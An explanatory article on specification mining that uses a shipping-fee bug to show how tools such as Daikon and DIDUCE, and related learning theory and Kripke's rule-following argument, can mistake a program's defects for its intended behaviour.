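# Inferring what a system is meant to do from what it does, when the system has bugs

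## What is inferred when a specification is read off a program?

Specification mining automatically infers rules about a program from its code or from records of its runs. The rules are candidates for a specification, which states what a program must do, whether or not it does. Researchers have built tools for this for more than two decades, and engineers use the results in testing, proofs of correctness and maintenance. But real programs contain bugs, and a tool that infers rules from what a program does may record a bug as a requirement. A related problem arises when an observer tries to infer a person's goals from actions that include mistakes.

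### Why programs lack specifications

Most programs come with little or no written specification. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) note in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that practitioners write test plans but seldom write specifications, and that the specifications people do write soon go out of date. In *Contract Usage and Evolution in Android Mobile Applications*, Ferreira, Mendes and colleagues (2025) searched 2,390 open-source Android apps for contracts, which are conditions that programmers write into the code, such as "this list must not be empty". The latest versions had a median of 334 methods (named blocks of code) per app and only 7 contract elements. In the Java apps, at least 80% of the conditions on inputs only checked whether a value was missing. In a shop's checkout code, such a check would guarantee that an order exists but would not specify what the customer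 should pay for shipping.

Written specifications are often missing largely because they take so much work to produce. Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002) point out in *Mining Specifications* that few people understand a program's inner rules, and that a specification of those rules may be useless for other programs. According to their project page, *Specification Mining*, there are also too many properties for anyone to write them all down.

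Several kinds of work depend on having a specification. Testers need a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether a program's output is correct. Tools can generate thousands of test inputs, but as Barr and colleagues explain, without an automatic oracle a person has to judge each result by hand. Verification also needs a specification, because it tries to prove that a program meets one on every possible input. In maintenance, a programmer who changes old code has to know which of its behaviour to preserve. Kang and Lo (2021), in *Adversarial Specification Mining*, add the outside users who work with software through its API (the set of functions it offers to other programs). Without a specification, these users must guess at correct use, and misuse of APIs is a leading cause of bugs and security holes.

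AI coding agents have made good specifications more valuable. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that these agents produce code faster than people can review it, so checkable specifications become the main safeguard against code that looks right but does the wrong thing. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), agents resolved 85.0% of a set of real software issues unaided, and between 94.0% and 96.2% when given a correct formal specification. Part of that gain came from the specification showing agents which functions to work on, but agents with the full specification still resolved 6.9 percentage points more issues on average than agents given only that hint. Agents that had to write their own specification did not benefit. Because existing code is plentiful and correct specifications are scarce, extracting specifications from code is tempting.

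### Behaviour, specification and intent

A program's behaviour is what it does when it runs. A trace is a record of one run, with details such as its calls, inputs, outputs and variable values. Ammons and colleagues print a trace in which each line holds one function call with its inputs and result. A call to *socket* returns 7, the next call passes that 7 to *bind*, and so on until the program closes the connection. Intended behaviour is what the people responsible for a system want it to do. A defect (also called a "bug" or "fault") is a part of a program that makes its behaviour depart from the intended behaviour.

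Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, make the same distinction in different terms. They use "function" for what people intend a system to do and "behaviour" for what the system does to carry it out. They also recognise that a system may fail either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification does not adequately describe the function. A program can therefore follow its written specification exactly and still not do what people intended.

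People who work on inference often use "specification" to mean a description of what a program does. *Specification Inference for Evolving Systems* (2023) defines a program's specification, at a given point in the program, as a set of assertions that are valid in every execution. Each assertion is an invariant, a condition that holds every time execution reaches that point. Under this definition a program cannot violate its own specification, however many bugs it has. The definition is right for some purposes, such as documenting what old code does, but confusion starts when someone treats such a specification as a statement of what the program must do.

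Inference tools produce three main kinds of rule:

- Conditions on values hold whenever execution reaches a given point, for example "the shipping fee is 0 or 5"; Daikon, a well-known invariant detector, infers rules like this from traces.
- Rules on the order of calls fix which function calls come before which others, for example "open a connection before reading from it"; call-order miners look for such patterns in traces.
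- Test assertions give the expected output for one particular input, for example "an order of 20 pays 5"; test generators such as EvoSuite get them by running the program and writing down the result.

### A shop with one bug

Suppose a shop means to ship orders of 50 or more free and to charge 5 for shipping on anything smaller. The programmer who wrote the checkout code tested for totals *above* 50, so an order of exactly 50 pays 5. All other orders come out right. A tool records three runs:

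| Order total | Fee the code charges | Fee the shop intends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 5 | 0 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 |

The tool has access to only the first two columns. Some of what it can infer from them is correct. For example, "the fee is 0 or 5" fits the three runs, is true of the code in general, and agrees with what the shop wants.

The rule "totals are below 100" fits the three runs equally well, but it is spurious. It holds for these runs only because nobody happened to place an order of 100 or more. Both the code and the shop would accept an order of 120.

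"An order of 50 pays 5" is an encoded defect, a rule that is true of the program but contrary to the intended behaviour. *METAMON* (2025) gives an example from the Apache Commons Lang library, into which researchers had planted a bug. Given the text "line.separator", one method should return "line", according to its documentation, but the faulty version returns "ine", and the automatically generated test asserts that "ine" is correct. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), classic generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop assert whatever the program currently does, and so assume that the code is correct. Such tests can catch accidental changes later on, but they cannot reveal a fault that was already there when the tool recorded them, as *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) points out. In the shop, a generated test would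 assert that an order of 50 pays 5. This would be a fault-enforcing test, meaning one that passes on the faulty code and fails once the fault is fixed, so a programmer who corrected the comparison would get a warning for fixing the bug.

Without the middle run, the tool has only two facts, that an order of 20 is charged 5 for shipping and an order of 80 is charged nothing. Free shipping might start at 21, 50, 51 or 80, and the inferred rules don't specify which. This is a missing rule. The faulty code and the corrected code would both have produced these two runs, so the runs contain no evidence of the bug. Ammons and colleagues describe a server program with the same property. On one rare path it quits without closing the socket through which it accepts connections, but any run that avoids that path leaves a correct trace.

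Set notation makes the differences exact. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, write Beh(R) for the behaviours that the requirement allows, Beh(I) for those of the implementation (the code), and Beh(S) for those that the specification allows. A faithful specification is one where Beh(S) = Beh(R). For the shop, each behaviour is a pair of a total and a fee, and the requirement and the code disagree about one total only. Beh(R) contains the pair (50, 0) where Beh(I) contains (50, 5). The three failures then look like this:

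- A spurious rule such as "totals are below 100" shuts out pairs like (120, 0), which belong to both Beh(R) and Beh(I).
- The encoded defect lets in (50, 5) and shuts out (50, 0).
- With the rule for 50 missing, Beh(S) contains both (50, 0) and (50, 5).

Wang and colleagues sort the specifications that language models write for faulty programs into classes similar to these. A "wrong" specification fails when a verifier checks the code against it, but it also disagrees with the requirement. A "misled" one passes because it follows the faulty code, and a "weak" one passes because it is too loose to expose the fault.

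Agreement with the code is therefore poor evidence for a specification when nobody knows whether the code is right. A faithful specification of the shop should fail a check against the code, because it sets the fee for an order of 50 at 0 and the code charges 5. Some tools nevertheless use this check as a filter. *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* (2026) describes a pipeline that hides the code from the language model that writes the specification, but then validates the result against that same code and rejects whatever the code contradicts. For the shop, this filter would reject "an order of 50 ships free", the one rule that could have exposed the bug.

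Lahiri proposes two measures of a specification's quality. A specification is sound if it does not reject valid implementations, and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. "Totals are below 100" is unsound because it would reject a correct program that handles an order of 120. A specification that does not cover an order of 50 is incomplete because it accepts the faulty code. The encoded defect, "An order of 50 pays 5", is the worst of the three failures because it is both unsound and incomplete. It rejects the corrected code and accepts the faulty code.

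### What more runs would change

One way to improve poor rules is to collect more traces. For example, a single order of 120 refutes the rule "totals are below 100". Barr and colleagues say that additional test cases can supply the data for more accurate invariants, though they consider perfect invariants almost impossible to get in practice. Kang and Lo's system, DICE, directs a test generator to search for runs that would break a set of inferred rules, which adds possible but uncommon uses of the software to the traces.

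More runs also fill in missing rules if they include the right inputs, but choosing inputs at random is a slow way to find them. If a tool draws whole-number totals at random from 1 to 1,000, a hundred runs have about a 90% chance of never hitting 50. A tool that tries values near the point where the fee changes will reach 50 much sooner, and running orders of 50 and 51 will show exactly where the code changes the fee.

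But the fee in the run at 50 is 5, so the missing rule is now inferred, but it encodes the program's defect. The rules inferred from only the orders of 20 and 80 were at least compatible with the corrected program, and adding the run at 50 makes them incompatible. Thorough testing of a faulty program makes the inferred rules more accurate about the program, including its faults.

More runs will not fix this. Every pair the tool records comes from the code, so the record is always a subset of Beh(I). As the record grows, it eliminates rules that are false of the code and fills the gaps. If it included every possible order, the strongest rule that fits it would describe Beh(I) exactly. The procedure never uses Beh(R). The pair (50, 0) is absent from Beh(I), so no run can produce it, and every order of 50 is recorded with a fee of 5. Ammons and colleagues face the same obstacle when they try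 to state the mining problem formally. If the traces they learn from may contain bugs, and nothing relates those traces to the set of correct ones, "there is no basis on which to choose" a specification. They get further only by assuming that working programs mostly behave correctly.

Recording more runs can eliminate a spurious rule only if the program sometimes breaks it, and some rules hold in every run although nobody required them. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives the example of a function that has to sort a list. If two items tie, the requirement may allow either order, and a test that expects one particular order would then reject a correct program. If the existing code always leaves tied items in their original order, the rule "tied items keep their order" will hold in every recorded run, as will "an order of 50 pays 5" and "an order of 20 pays 5". The first is a harmless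 detail of the implementation, the second is a bug and the third is a real requirement, but all three fit the traces equally well. Lahiri writes that the user is the only oracle for a generated specification.

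## Can behaviour alone show which parts of it are mistakes?

Ammons and colleagues made four attempts to state exactly what a specification miner has to do. The first three versions of the problem have no solution, even for a learner with unlimited computing time. The fourth lets the learner discount bugs, but only by assuming that bugs are uncommon.

### Four versions of the mining problem

In Problem 2.1, *I* is the set of all traces that programs could produce when they use some API, and *C* is the subset of correct traces. The miner receives some traces from *I*, without labels showing which are in *C*, and has to find an automaton that generates exactly the traces in *C*. An automaton is a diagram of states joined by arrows, where each arrow carries a function call and each path from start to finish gives one allowed trace. No miner can always do this, because *C* could be any subset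 of *I*, including one that no automaton can generate.

Ammons and colleagues therefore require *C* to be regular, meaning that an automaton with finitely many states can generate it. Whole traces often break this requirement. A program that reserves *n* blocks of memory and later releases them all makes *n* reserve calls and then *n* release calls, and no finite automaton can keep the two counts equal for every *n*. But the calls for any one block are just "reserve, release". So the miner cuts each trace into scenarios, which are extracts about a few related objects, and gives the objects standard names so that similar extracts look the same.

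Problem 2.2, which asks for the set of correct scenarios, is still impossible to solve. To allow for buggy programs, Ammons and colleagues let the training data contain any scenarios, correct or not. Suppose the data are "open, read, close" and "open, read". The second scenario might be a bug, because the program never closes the file, or it might be a legitimate use. The correct set could include both scenarios, either one or neither, and the problem permits the same training data in all four cases, so the data are not even weak evidence for one answer over another. A solvable version must relate what is correct to what the tool records.

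### Why correct traces are not enough

Problem 2.3 adds the strongest possible connection by assuming that every recorded scenario is correct. The learner receives an endless sequence containing every correct scenario at least once and no incorrect ones, and it proposes an automaton after each example. It succeeds if, from some point on, its proposal is right and never changes, and it does not have to detect when it has reached that point. But E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can do this for every regular set.

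A file-reading example shows how the proof works. Suppose correct use means opening a file, reading it some number of times and closing it. The limit on reads might be zero, one, two and so on, or there might be no limit. Each possibility gives a regular set of scenarios. We first show the learner "open, close" repeatedly. If the limit is zero, this is the only valid scenario, so a successful learner must eventually propose "no reads". Once it does, we add scenarios with one read until it proposes "at most one read", then scenarios with two reads, and so on. The full sequence includes every possible number of reads, so it is a complete set of examples for "no limit", but the learner never settles on that answer because it keeps changing its proposal.

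The theorem rules out a learner that works for all regular sets and all orders of presentation, which is a demanding standard. Johnson (2004) notes that people disagree about what the theorem shows, although many cognitive scientists have used it to argue that children must be born with some knowledge specific to language. The difficulty disappears if the number of candidates is finite, as with all automata with at most 20 states over a fixed list of calls. The learner can then always propose a smallest candidate set that contains everything it has seen, and it will eventually be right.

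That fix works only if the examples are correct. If some are bugs, the smallest set that contains all the examples also contains those bugs. Gold showed that labels help much more, since a learner can identify any regular set if someone marks each example as inside or outside it. Running a program produces examples without those labels.

### Treating bugs as uncommon

Problem 2.4 replaces the set of correct scenarios with a probability distribution. The target is a probabilistic automaton *M*, which has a probability on each arrow and so generates some scenarios more often than others. The learner must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, an automaton whose distribution is within a distance ε of the true one. It must do this in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of different calls.

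Even this version is too hard to solve efficiently in general. Researchers had found an efficient method for automata without loops, but many interesting rules about programs contain loops, so Ammons and colleagues used a practical learner with no guarantee of accuracy. Faster computers would help with that difficulty, but not with the more basic one that the target is no longer correctness. A perfect solution to Problem 2.4 would give the frequency with which programs produce each scenario, but we would still need a reason to treat the frequent ones as correct.

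Here Ammons and colleagues rely on their assumption that working programs mostly behave correctly, because such programs have presumably passed some tests. They say that, "intuitively", *M* gives correct traces high probabilities and incorrect ones low probabilities. Their tool then deletes the parts of the learned automaton that a generated scenario is unlikely to pass through. The assumption can fail, as it did when they tried the tool on programs for the X11 window system. The tool could not find the rule they were looking for until they removed the buggy traces.

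### Random slips and a fixed defect

Whether frequency is good evidence of correctness depends on how the mistakes arise. Suppose a clerk, rather than a program, works out the shop's shipping fees. The clerk knows the policy but makes mistakes on 10% of orders, at random and independently. Out of ten orders of exactly 50, the clerk ships nine free and charges 5 for the other. An observer wants to know which fee the shop intends.

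If the shop intends free shipping at 50, the clerk got nine orders right and slipped once, which has probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.04. If the shop intends to charge 5, the clerk slipped nine times and got one order right, which has probability 0.1⁹ × 0.9, or about 0.0000000009. (These figures are for one particular order of events. Counting the other orders multiplies both by ten and leaves their ratio alone.) The ratio is

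(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / (0.1⁹ × 0.9) = 9⁸ = 43,046,721.

So the ten orders favour "free" by about 43 million to one. Even an observer who first thought "free" a thousand times less likely than "charge" would now favour it by about 43,000 to one. The observer can also tell from behaviour which of the ten orders was the mistake. In general, with a slip rate *e*, *f* free orders and *c* charged ones, the ratio is ((1 − *e*)/*e*) raised to the power *f* − *c*, so the evidence grows very quickly as orders accumulate.

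Now go back to the checkout program, which charges 5 on every order of 50. Suppose that, before seeing any runs, an observer thinks the two fees equally likely to be intended and expects one program in a hundred to get this comparison wrong. There are four possibilities:

| Intended fee at 50 | Code | Fee in every run at 50 | Probability before any run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | right | 0 | 49.5% |
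| 0 | wrong | 5 | 0.5% |
| 5 | right | 5 | 49.5% |
| 5 | wrong | 0 | 0.5% |

The first run at 50 eliminates the two rows with a fee of 0. That leaves "free intended, code wrong" and "charge intended, code right", with odds of 99 to one in favour of the latter, as they were before the run. Both predict with certainty that every further order of 50 will be charged 5, so repeating the run can't change the odds. The odds come entirely from the observer's belief about how often programmers make this error. The observer therefore continues to favour "charge intended, code right", which is false in this shop.

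Evidence accumulates over the clerk's orders because the clerk's slips are independent of one another, not because the two error rates differ. If a clerk with a 1% slip rate, the same as the program's error rate, charged 5 on ten orders out of ten, the odds that the shop intended the charge would be 99¹⁰ to one, or about 90 billion billion to one. A tool that wrongly applied the 10% clerk's model to ten runs of the faulty program would calculate odds of 9¹⁰ to one, or about 3.5 billion to one, that the bug was intended, and further runs would raise those odds.

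Usual behaviour is evidence of correct behaviour only if errors are rare, independent and not shared. Errors must be rare because otherwise the usual behaviour can itself be the mistake, as when a clerk charges the wrong fee on 60% of orders. They must be independent for repeated observations to count separately. Repeated runs of one program rarely meet this condition, because a program that mishandles an input usually does so every time, so ten identical runs amount to one observation. Pooling programs by different programmers comes closer, but only if the programmers do not share the mistake, for example by copying the same faulty code.

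Random errors increase the number of examples a learner needs, but they do not stop it from learning. In *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988), Angluin and Laird studied a learner whose examples carry labels, where each label has an independent probability η of being flipped. If η is below one half, the learner can choose from a finite list of candidate rules the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. With enough examples, that rule will probably be as accurate as anyone wants. The number of examples in their guarantee grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 1.6 at a noise rate of 10% and 100 at 45%.

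*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) considers learning from examples when an adversary chooses the faulty ones. It shows that, for all but trivial sets of candidate rules, a learner can guarantee an error rate of ε only if the share of faulty examples is below ε/(1 + ε). With 10% of examples faulty, no amount of data can guarantee an error rate below about 11%. In the proof, the adversary chooses errors that make two different rules produce the same data.

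The bug has this same effect, even though the shop's programmer was not an adversary. With the bug, a shop that intends to offer free shipping on orders of 50 or more produces exactly the same records as a shop that intends to offer it only above 50. The bug can also affect very few orders. If 2% of orders come to exactly 50, the code is right on the other 98% and wrong on every order of 50, so a low average error rate does not show that the code is right at the one total where the two rules differ.

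Some defects produce more suspicious behaviour. If the code charged 5 to ship an order of 63 but shipped orders of 62 and 64 free, anyone who expects shops to use a single cut-off would suspect a bug. That suspicion depends on a belief about what shops want as well as on the records. The belief doesn't help reveal the actual bug, because "free above 50" is an ordinary shipping policy.

### Changing the program instead of watching it

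A tool can also test an inferred rule by breaking it. *Testing Mined Specifications* (Gabel and Su, 2012) defines a true specification as one that is necessary for the program to be correct. Its tool takes an inferred rule, such as "call *reset* before *execute*", changes the program to break the rule, and runs tests on the changed program. In this example the program crashes, which is evidence that the rule is necessary. In another example, the order of two calls is a coincidence, because they set unrelated properties of a file. The tests still pass when the tool swaps the calls, so it rejects the rule.

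This improves on counting, because a coincidence can hold in every recorded run and still fail the experiment. But somebody has to decide whether the changed program is correct. Gabel and Su call this "a circular dilemma", since a fully reliable check of a specification would require a specification, so they use tests as an approximation.

In the shop example, the result depends on where the tests came from. Suppose the tool changes the code so that an order of 50 ships free. If the tests contain fees that another tool recorded from the old code, the changed program fails, and "an order of 50 pays 5" looks like a necessary rule. If someone wrote the tests from the shop's policy, the changed program passes and the tool rejects the rule. The experiment is the same in both cases, so the information that exposes the bug comes from the person who wrote the tests.

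### Kripke's argument about machines

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that even a complete account of a machine, covering how its parts work and how it would behave on every possible input, would not settle what it is meant to compute. In his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, he imagines a sceptic who asks what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out the argument using a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. All their past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

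Kripke argues that a person's dispositions to answer sums, including sums they have never been asked for, can't determine which function they mean, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose someone consistently answers 10 to "6 + 5", 11 to "6 + 6" and 12 to "6 + 7". They may mean addition and make a systematic error, or they may be correctly following some other rule. If they mean whatever function fits their dispositions, they can't be making an error. An observer can call the answers errors only after deciding that the person means addition.

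*Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016), which draws mainly on a 1984 lecture, explains why Kripke thought that machines don't solve this problem, even though a calculator follows its design mechanically. Real machines have limited memory, sometimes malfunction and eventually break down, so no physical machine gives the right product for every pair of numbers. A calculator's outputs also fit "nultiplication", which Burgess defines as the product for numbers below some enormous *N* and zero otherwise. We can't rule this out by saying that the calculator *would* give the right product if it never malfunctioned, because physics has no category of malfunction. A physical object malfunctions only relative to some program that it is supposed to carry out. For example, the checkout code malfunctions at 50 if the intended rule is "free from 50", but not if it is "free above 50".

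Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact about what a person means. A software engineer doesn't need to go that far, because the shop's managers do have a policy and someone can ask them about it. Burgess points out that people rarely notice the problem with ordinary computers because human designers had definite intentions for them. The argument applies fully to a machine that "just fell from the sky". A tool that works from behaviour alone faces a similar problem, because it treats a designed program as if nobody had designed it.

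### Replies to Kripke

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, defends the usual definition of what makes a physical device compute one function and not another, arguing that it escapes Kripke's objections and need not be circular. If that is right, there can be a fact about whether a device multiplies or nultiplies. But this would not help find the shop's bug. We already know which function the checkout code computes, and that it charges 5 at 50, but we still need to know which function it should compute.

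Another reply appeals to simplicity. On this view, multiplication is a simpler function than nultiplication. In a version that Burgess draws from the philosopher David Lewis, multiplication follows a more natural division in reality. Kripke answered the simplicity version by noting that nobody had worked out the relevant measure, and that a human measure of simplicity would itself need interpreting. In software, a preference for simple rules is still useful, and it would catch the odd charge at 63. But "free from 50" and "free above 50" are about equally simple, and off-by-one errors at a boundary will often turn one reasonable rule into another.

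In the literature on miscomputation, errors are relative to a specification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, Raymond Turner holds that a description becomes a specification when people give it "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact. A model and a specification may contain identical statements, but people correct a model when it disagrees with the system, whereas they correct the system when it disagrees with a specification. *Computational Intention* calls this the "direction of governance" and separates it from the question of whether the description and the system match. "An order of 50 pays 5" is an accurate model of the checkout code, but its accuracy does not make it a specification for that code.

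Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, classify errors by where they occur between the original intention and the running machine. Applied to the shop, their approach shows how many different histories can lie behind the same record of an order of 50 paying 5:

- The shop wanted to charge 5, and nothing went wrong.
- The shop wanted free shipping from 50 and its written specification said so, but the programmer typed the wrong comparison.
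- The shop wanted free shipping from 50, but whoever wrote the specification put "above 50", and the programmer followed it exactly.

This is a good answer to the objection that "malfunction" has no definite meaning for a computer. Once people have settled on an intention and a specification, whether something went wrong, and at which stage, is a matter of fact. But the answer relies on that intention and specification, which an observer who sees only the behaviour does not have.

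Comparing the system with other copies does not help either. A faulty kettle stands out because other kettles of the same model boil water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Floridi, Fresco and Primiero that one copy of a program cannot fail where the others work, because all copies carry out the same instructions. Every copy of the checkout program charges 5 at 50, so no copy differs from the others.

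Comparing the program with ones that other people wrote is more promising. It resembles the solution that Kripke found in Wittgenstein, on which we are justified in saying that someone means addition if their answers agree with those of the wider community. The philosopher Simon Blackburn objected that the community faces the same problem as an isolated person. If whatever seems right to the person counts as right, then so does whatever seems right to the community, and the community as a whole can never be wrong. When different programmers' software behaves the same way, that is evidence that the behaviour is not one programmer's slip, but they may all have made the same mistake.

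## How do invariant detectors work, and what do their results describe?

Daikon, the best-known invariant detector, starts with a long list of possible conditions on a program's values and deletes any condition as soon as a recorded run breaks it. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues set out the method in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (2001), and researchers still compare new detectors against it.

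### From runs to conditions

According to the Daikon manual, the user first runs the program under a tracer, which records the values of variables whenever execution enters or leaves a function, and then runs the detector on the recorded files. Daikon also keeps each input's value on entry, so it can relate a function's result to its inputs.

Suppose the shop's checkout function compares the order total with a variable called *limit*, which is always 50, and returns a fee. Daikon fills in its templates with these variables to produce candidates. Some templates are conditions on one variable, for example that it is constant, is never zero or stays within a range. Others relate two or three variables, for example that one is smaller than another or that *y* = *ax* + *b*. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) reports that the mature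 version has 75 kinds of condition. Daikon also applies them to derived values, such as the length or sum of a list.

Daikon then checks the candidates against one recorded sample at a time. The three orders from the earlier example have these effects:

| Candidate | Total 20, fee 5 | Total 50, fee 5 | Total 80, fee 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The fee is never 0 | holds | holds | deleted |
| The total is at most *limit* | holds | holds | deleted |
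| The fee is 0 or 5 | holds | holds | holds |
| The fee is less than the total | holds | holds | holds |

The template "fee = *a* × total + *b*" starts with *a* and *b* unknown. The first two orders fix them at 0 and 5. The third order contradicts the resulting equation, so Daikon deletes it and never checks it again. Most candidates fail quickly, so the amount of computation depends mainly on how many survive.

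### Testing for coincidence

After only three orders, many candidates survive by luck. Daikon therefore calculates how likely each survivor would be to hold throughout if the values were random, and it reports the condition only if that probability is below a chosen limit. Take the condition "*x* is never 0", and suppose that *x* is equally likely to take any of *r* values, one of which is 0. One sample misses 0 with probability 1 − 1/*r*, so *s* independent samples all miss it with probability

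(1 − 1/*r*)^*s*.

Suppose the checkout code stores the difference between the total and *limit*, and the test orders have totals spread evenly from 1 to 1,000. The difference has 1,000 possible values and is zero only for an order of exactly 50. With 100 orders, as before, there is about a 90% chance that none is exactly 50, so Daikon does not report "the difference is never 0" even if none of them produces a zero. At the 1% threshold that Ernst and colleagues used in 2001, Daikon would report the condition only after 4,603 orders without a 50.

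A detector could easily report a spurious rule if the test values are not really random. If every item in the test data costs 20, no order will ever total 50, and a long enough test will produce a spurious rule about the one total that the code gets wrong. Ernst and colleagues stress that the limit is only for choosing which conditions are worth showing to a programmer, and does not measure how likely a condition is to be true for all inputs. They recommend a limit much lower than 1% in practice, because at 1% a million coincidental candidates could produce about 10,000 spurious reports.

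Daikon uses a different test for ranges. It reports an upper or lower bound if values near the bound are about as common as expected and none lie beyond it, or if the extreme value is unusually common. Ernst and colleagues tried this on a program that adds up the numbers in a list, using 100 random lists of 7 to 13 numbers between −100 and 100. Daikon reported that the lists had 7 to 13 numbers, none below −100. Both results came from how the researchers had generated the lists. Larger sets of lists generated the same way always produced the upper bound of 100 as well, but the bounds disappeared when the researchers drew the lists from a different distribution. The test can show that a pattern is not due to chance in a small sample, but it can't show whether a limit comes from the program or from someone's choice of inputs.

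Finally, Daikon removes redundant conditions. For example, it leaves out "the fee is at least 0" when it reports "the fee is 0 or 5", because the second implies the first. Daikon can also skip comparisons between unrelated variables, such as a temperature and a time.

### Goal, code and inputs in one list

Ernst and colleagues wrote in 2007 that Daikon's output contains information about the program's goal, its particular implementation and the inputs it received. The output does not show which of these three a reported property comes from. In their example, Daikon analyzes a program that manages a stack of objects and reports that no object on the stack is null. The program would accept a null, but the tests never supply one.

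The shop's output would be a similar mixture. Suppose the tests place several orders at every whole total from 1 to 200. Daikon infers separate conditions for each place where a function returns, and the checkout code has one return for free shipping and another for the charge:

| Where the condition applies | Faulty code | Corrected code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return with free shipping | total > *limit* | total ≥ *limit* |
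| Return with a charge of 5 | total ≤ *limit* | total < *limit* |
| Either return | fee is 0 or 5; total is 1 to 200 | fee is 0 or 5; total is 1 to 200 |

In the faulty column, "fee is 0 or 5" is a real requirement, "total is 1 to 200" describes the tests, and "total ≤ *limit*" comes from the bug. All three passed the same checks. Spotting the wrong symbol requires knowing the shop's policy, so someone using Daikon to find out that policy could not spot it.

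According to a University of Washington course page, Daikon may also miss parts of the true specification because it can report only a limited number of properties. Adding templates would reduce that problem, but it would not help with "total ≤ *limit*", because the existing templates can already express the correct rule.

### Constant bugs and occasional failures

A bug that affects every relevant run, like the one at 50, leaves a false requirement in Daikon's output. An occasional failure removes a true one. If the shop's server charges the fee twice on one order in 10,000, the fee on that order is 10, and Daikon deletes "the fee is 0 or 5" even though the other 9,999 orders fit it. Ammons and colleagues' miner would probably treat such a rare event as noise, but Daikon does not.

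Two programmers used Daikon to extend *replace*, a program that substitutes one piece of text for another. They expected one position in an array always to be smaller than another, but Daikon reported only that it was smaller or equal. They searched the traces for the exceptions and found that some long patterns ran past the end of a 100-element array, a bug that a test suite of 5,542 cases had not revealed. Ernst and colleagues then recomputed the invariants without the offending runs so that the work could continue. Daikon's output helped because the programmers had an expectation to compare it with. Without one, "smaller or equal" would have looked like an ordinary fact about the program.

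Ernst and colleagues also examined 424 student programs for an assignment on sharing pizza fairly. They picked eight relevant conditions from programs with full marks and counted how many of these Daikon found in each program. All the programs with a grade of 12 had two or three, while most with the top grade of 18 had four or more. The match was imperfect, partly because some programs calculated a key value while printing it and never stored it where Daikon could detect it. Still, the result fits the idea that faulty programs break conditions that correct ones maintain. However, the graders had already identified the good programs, and without their marks a missing condition would not have indicated a bug.

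Leaving out failed runs restores a deleted condition only if the bug is absent from the runs that pass. *SemLoc* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a bug that is present in passing runs. A function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities should first subtract the largest number from all of them, to keep later values from growing too large, but the faulty version adds it. Shifting every number by the same amount does not change the probabilities, so tests with small inputs still pass. On inputs around 1,000, the calculation overflows and the tests fail.

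After the shift, no number should be above zero. The faulty code breaks this condition even in the tests that pass, so a detector that uses only passing runs will discard it. The opposite condition, that no shifted number is below zero, holds in both passing tests. Yang and colleagues compared invariants that Daikon inferred from passing tests with conditions that language models wrote, using violations of each to locate bugs. The faulty line ranked first in 3.8% of programs with Daikon's invariants and in 32.2% with the models' conditions. The models had a considerable advantage because their prompt included the failing tests and stated that the function was buggy.

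### Reporting the exceptions

Daikon silently discards a condition when a run breaks it. *Tracking Down Software Bugs Using Automatic Anomaly Detection* (Hangal and Lam, 2002) describes DIDUCE, a tool that reports the break as a possible bug. DIDUCE starts with the strictest hypothesis, that an expression will always have the first value it took. When a new value breaks this hypothesis, DIDUCE reports the violation, relaxes the hypothesis to allow the value, and lets the program continue. The user can also start with a training period, in which DIDUCE relaxes its hypotheses without reporting anything.

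To save memory, DIDUCE records only which binary digits of a value have changed. A fee of 5 is 101 in binary and a fee of 0 is 000, so after seeing both, it lets the first and last digits vary, which allows 0, 1, 4 and 5. A double charge of 10, or 1010, changes two more digits and triggers a report. DIDUCE calculates confidence in a hypothesis by dividing the number of observations by the number of values the hypothesis allows. If the double charge follows 10,000 normal orders, confidence drops from 2,500 to about 625, and the size of the drop determines how prominent the report is.

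So DIDUCE reports the double charge, which would make Daikon discard a correct invariant, and the report can help the programmer find the bug. But DIDUCE doesn't report the charge of 5 on an order of 50, because many earlier fees were also 5.

An unusual value is not necessarily wrong, but reporting it can still reveal a bug. Hangal and Lam ran DIDUCE on a simulator of computer memory, in which each storage slot had status 0, 1 or 2. Code that searched for slots to reuse should have accepted 0 or 2, but it accepted only 0. Status 2 was so rare at that point that DIDUCE had inferred the rule "the status is 0 or 1". When a 2 finally appeared, DIDUCE reported it, and the programmer immediately saw the bug. The 2 was legitimate and so the inferred rule was spurious, but the report was useful because programmers often forget rare cases. Of the 40 reports in that run with a confidence drop above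 100, only this one pointed to an actual error.

DIDUCE can also change its hypotheses to allow behaviour caused by a bug. Early in the simulation, it warned that the simulated time had moved backwards because of a real bug, but nobody noticed the warning among the many others. DIDUCE gives such a warning only once, then treats the new behaviour as allowed. Hangal and Lam suggest that long-running programs may not need separate training, assuming the early part of the run contains no bugs.

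### Proof instead of observation

Static tools analyze the code itself, so they can cover runs that nobody has recorded. Houdini, an early static tool for Java, also starts with a long list of candidates. It gives the program and all the candidates to a checker, which tries to prove each one. Houdini deletes the candidates that fail and repeats the check, because some of the successful proofs may have relied on a deleted candidate. It stops when all the remaining candidates pass.

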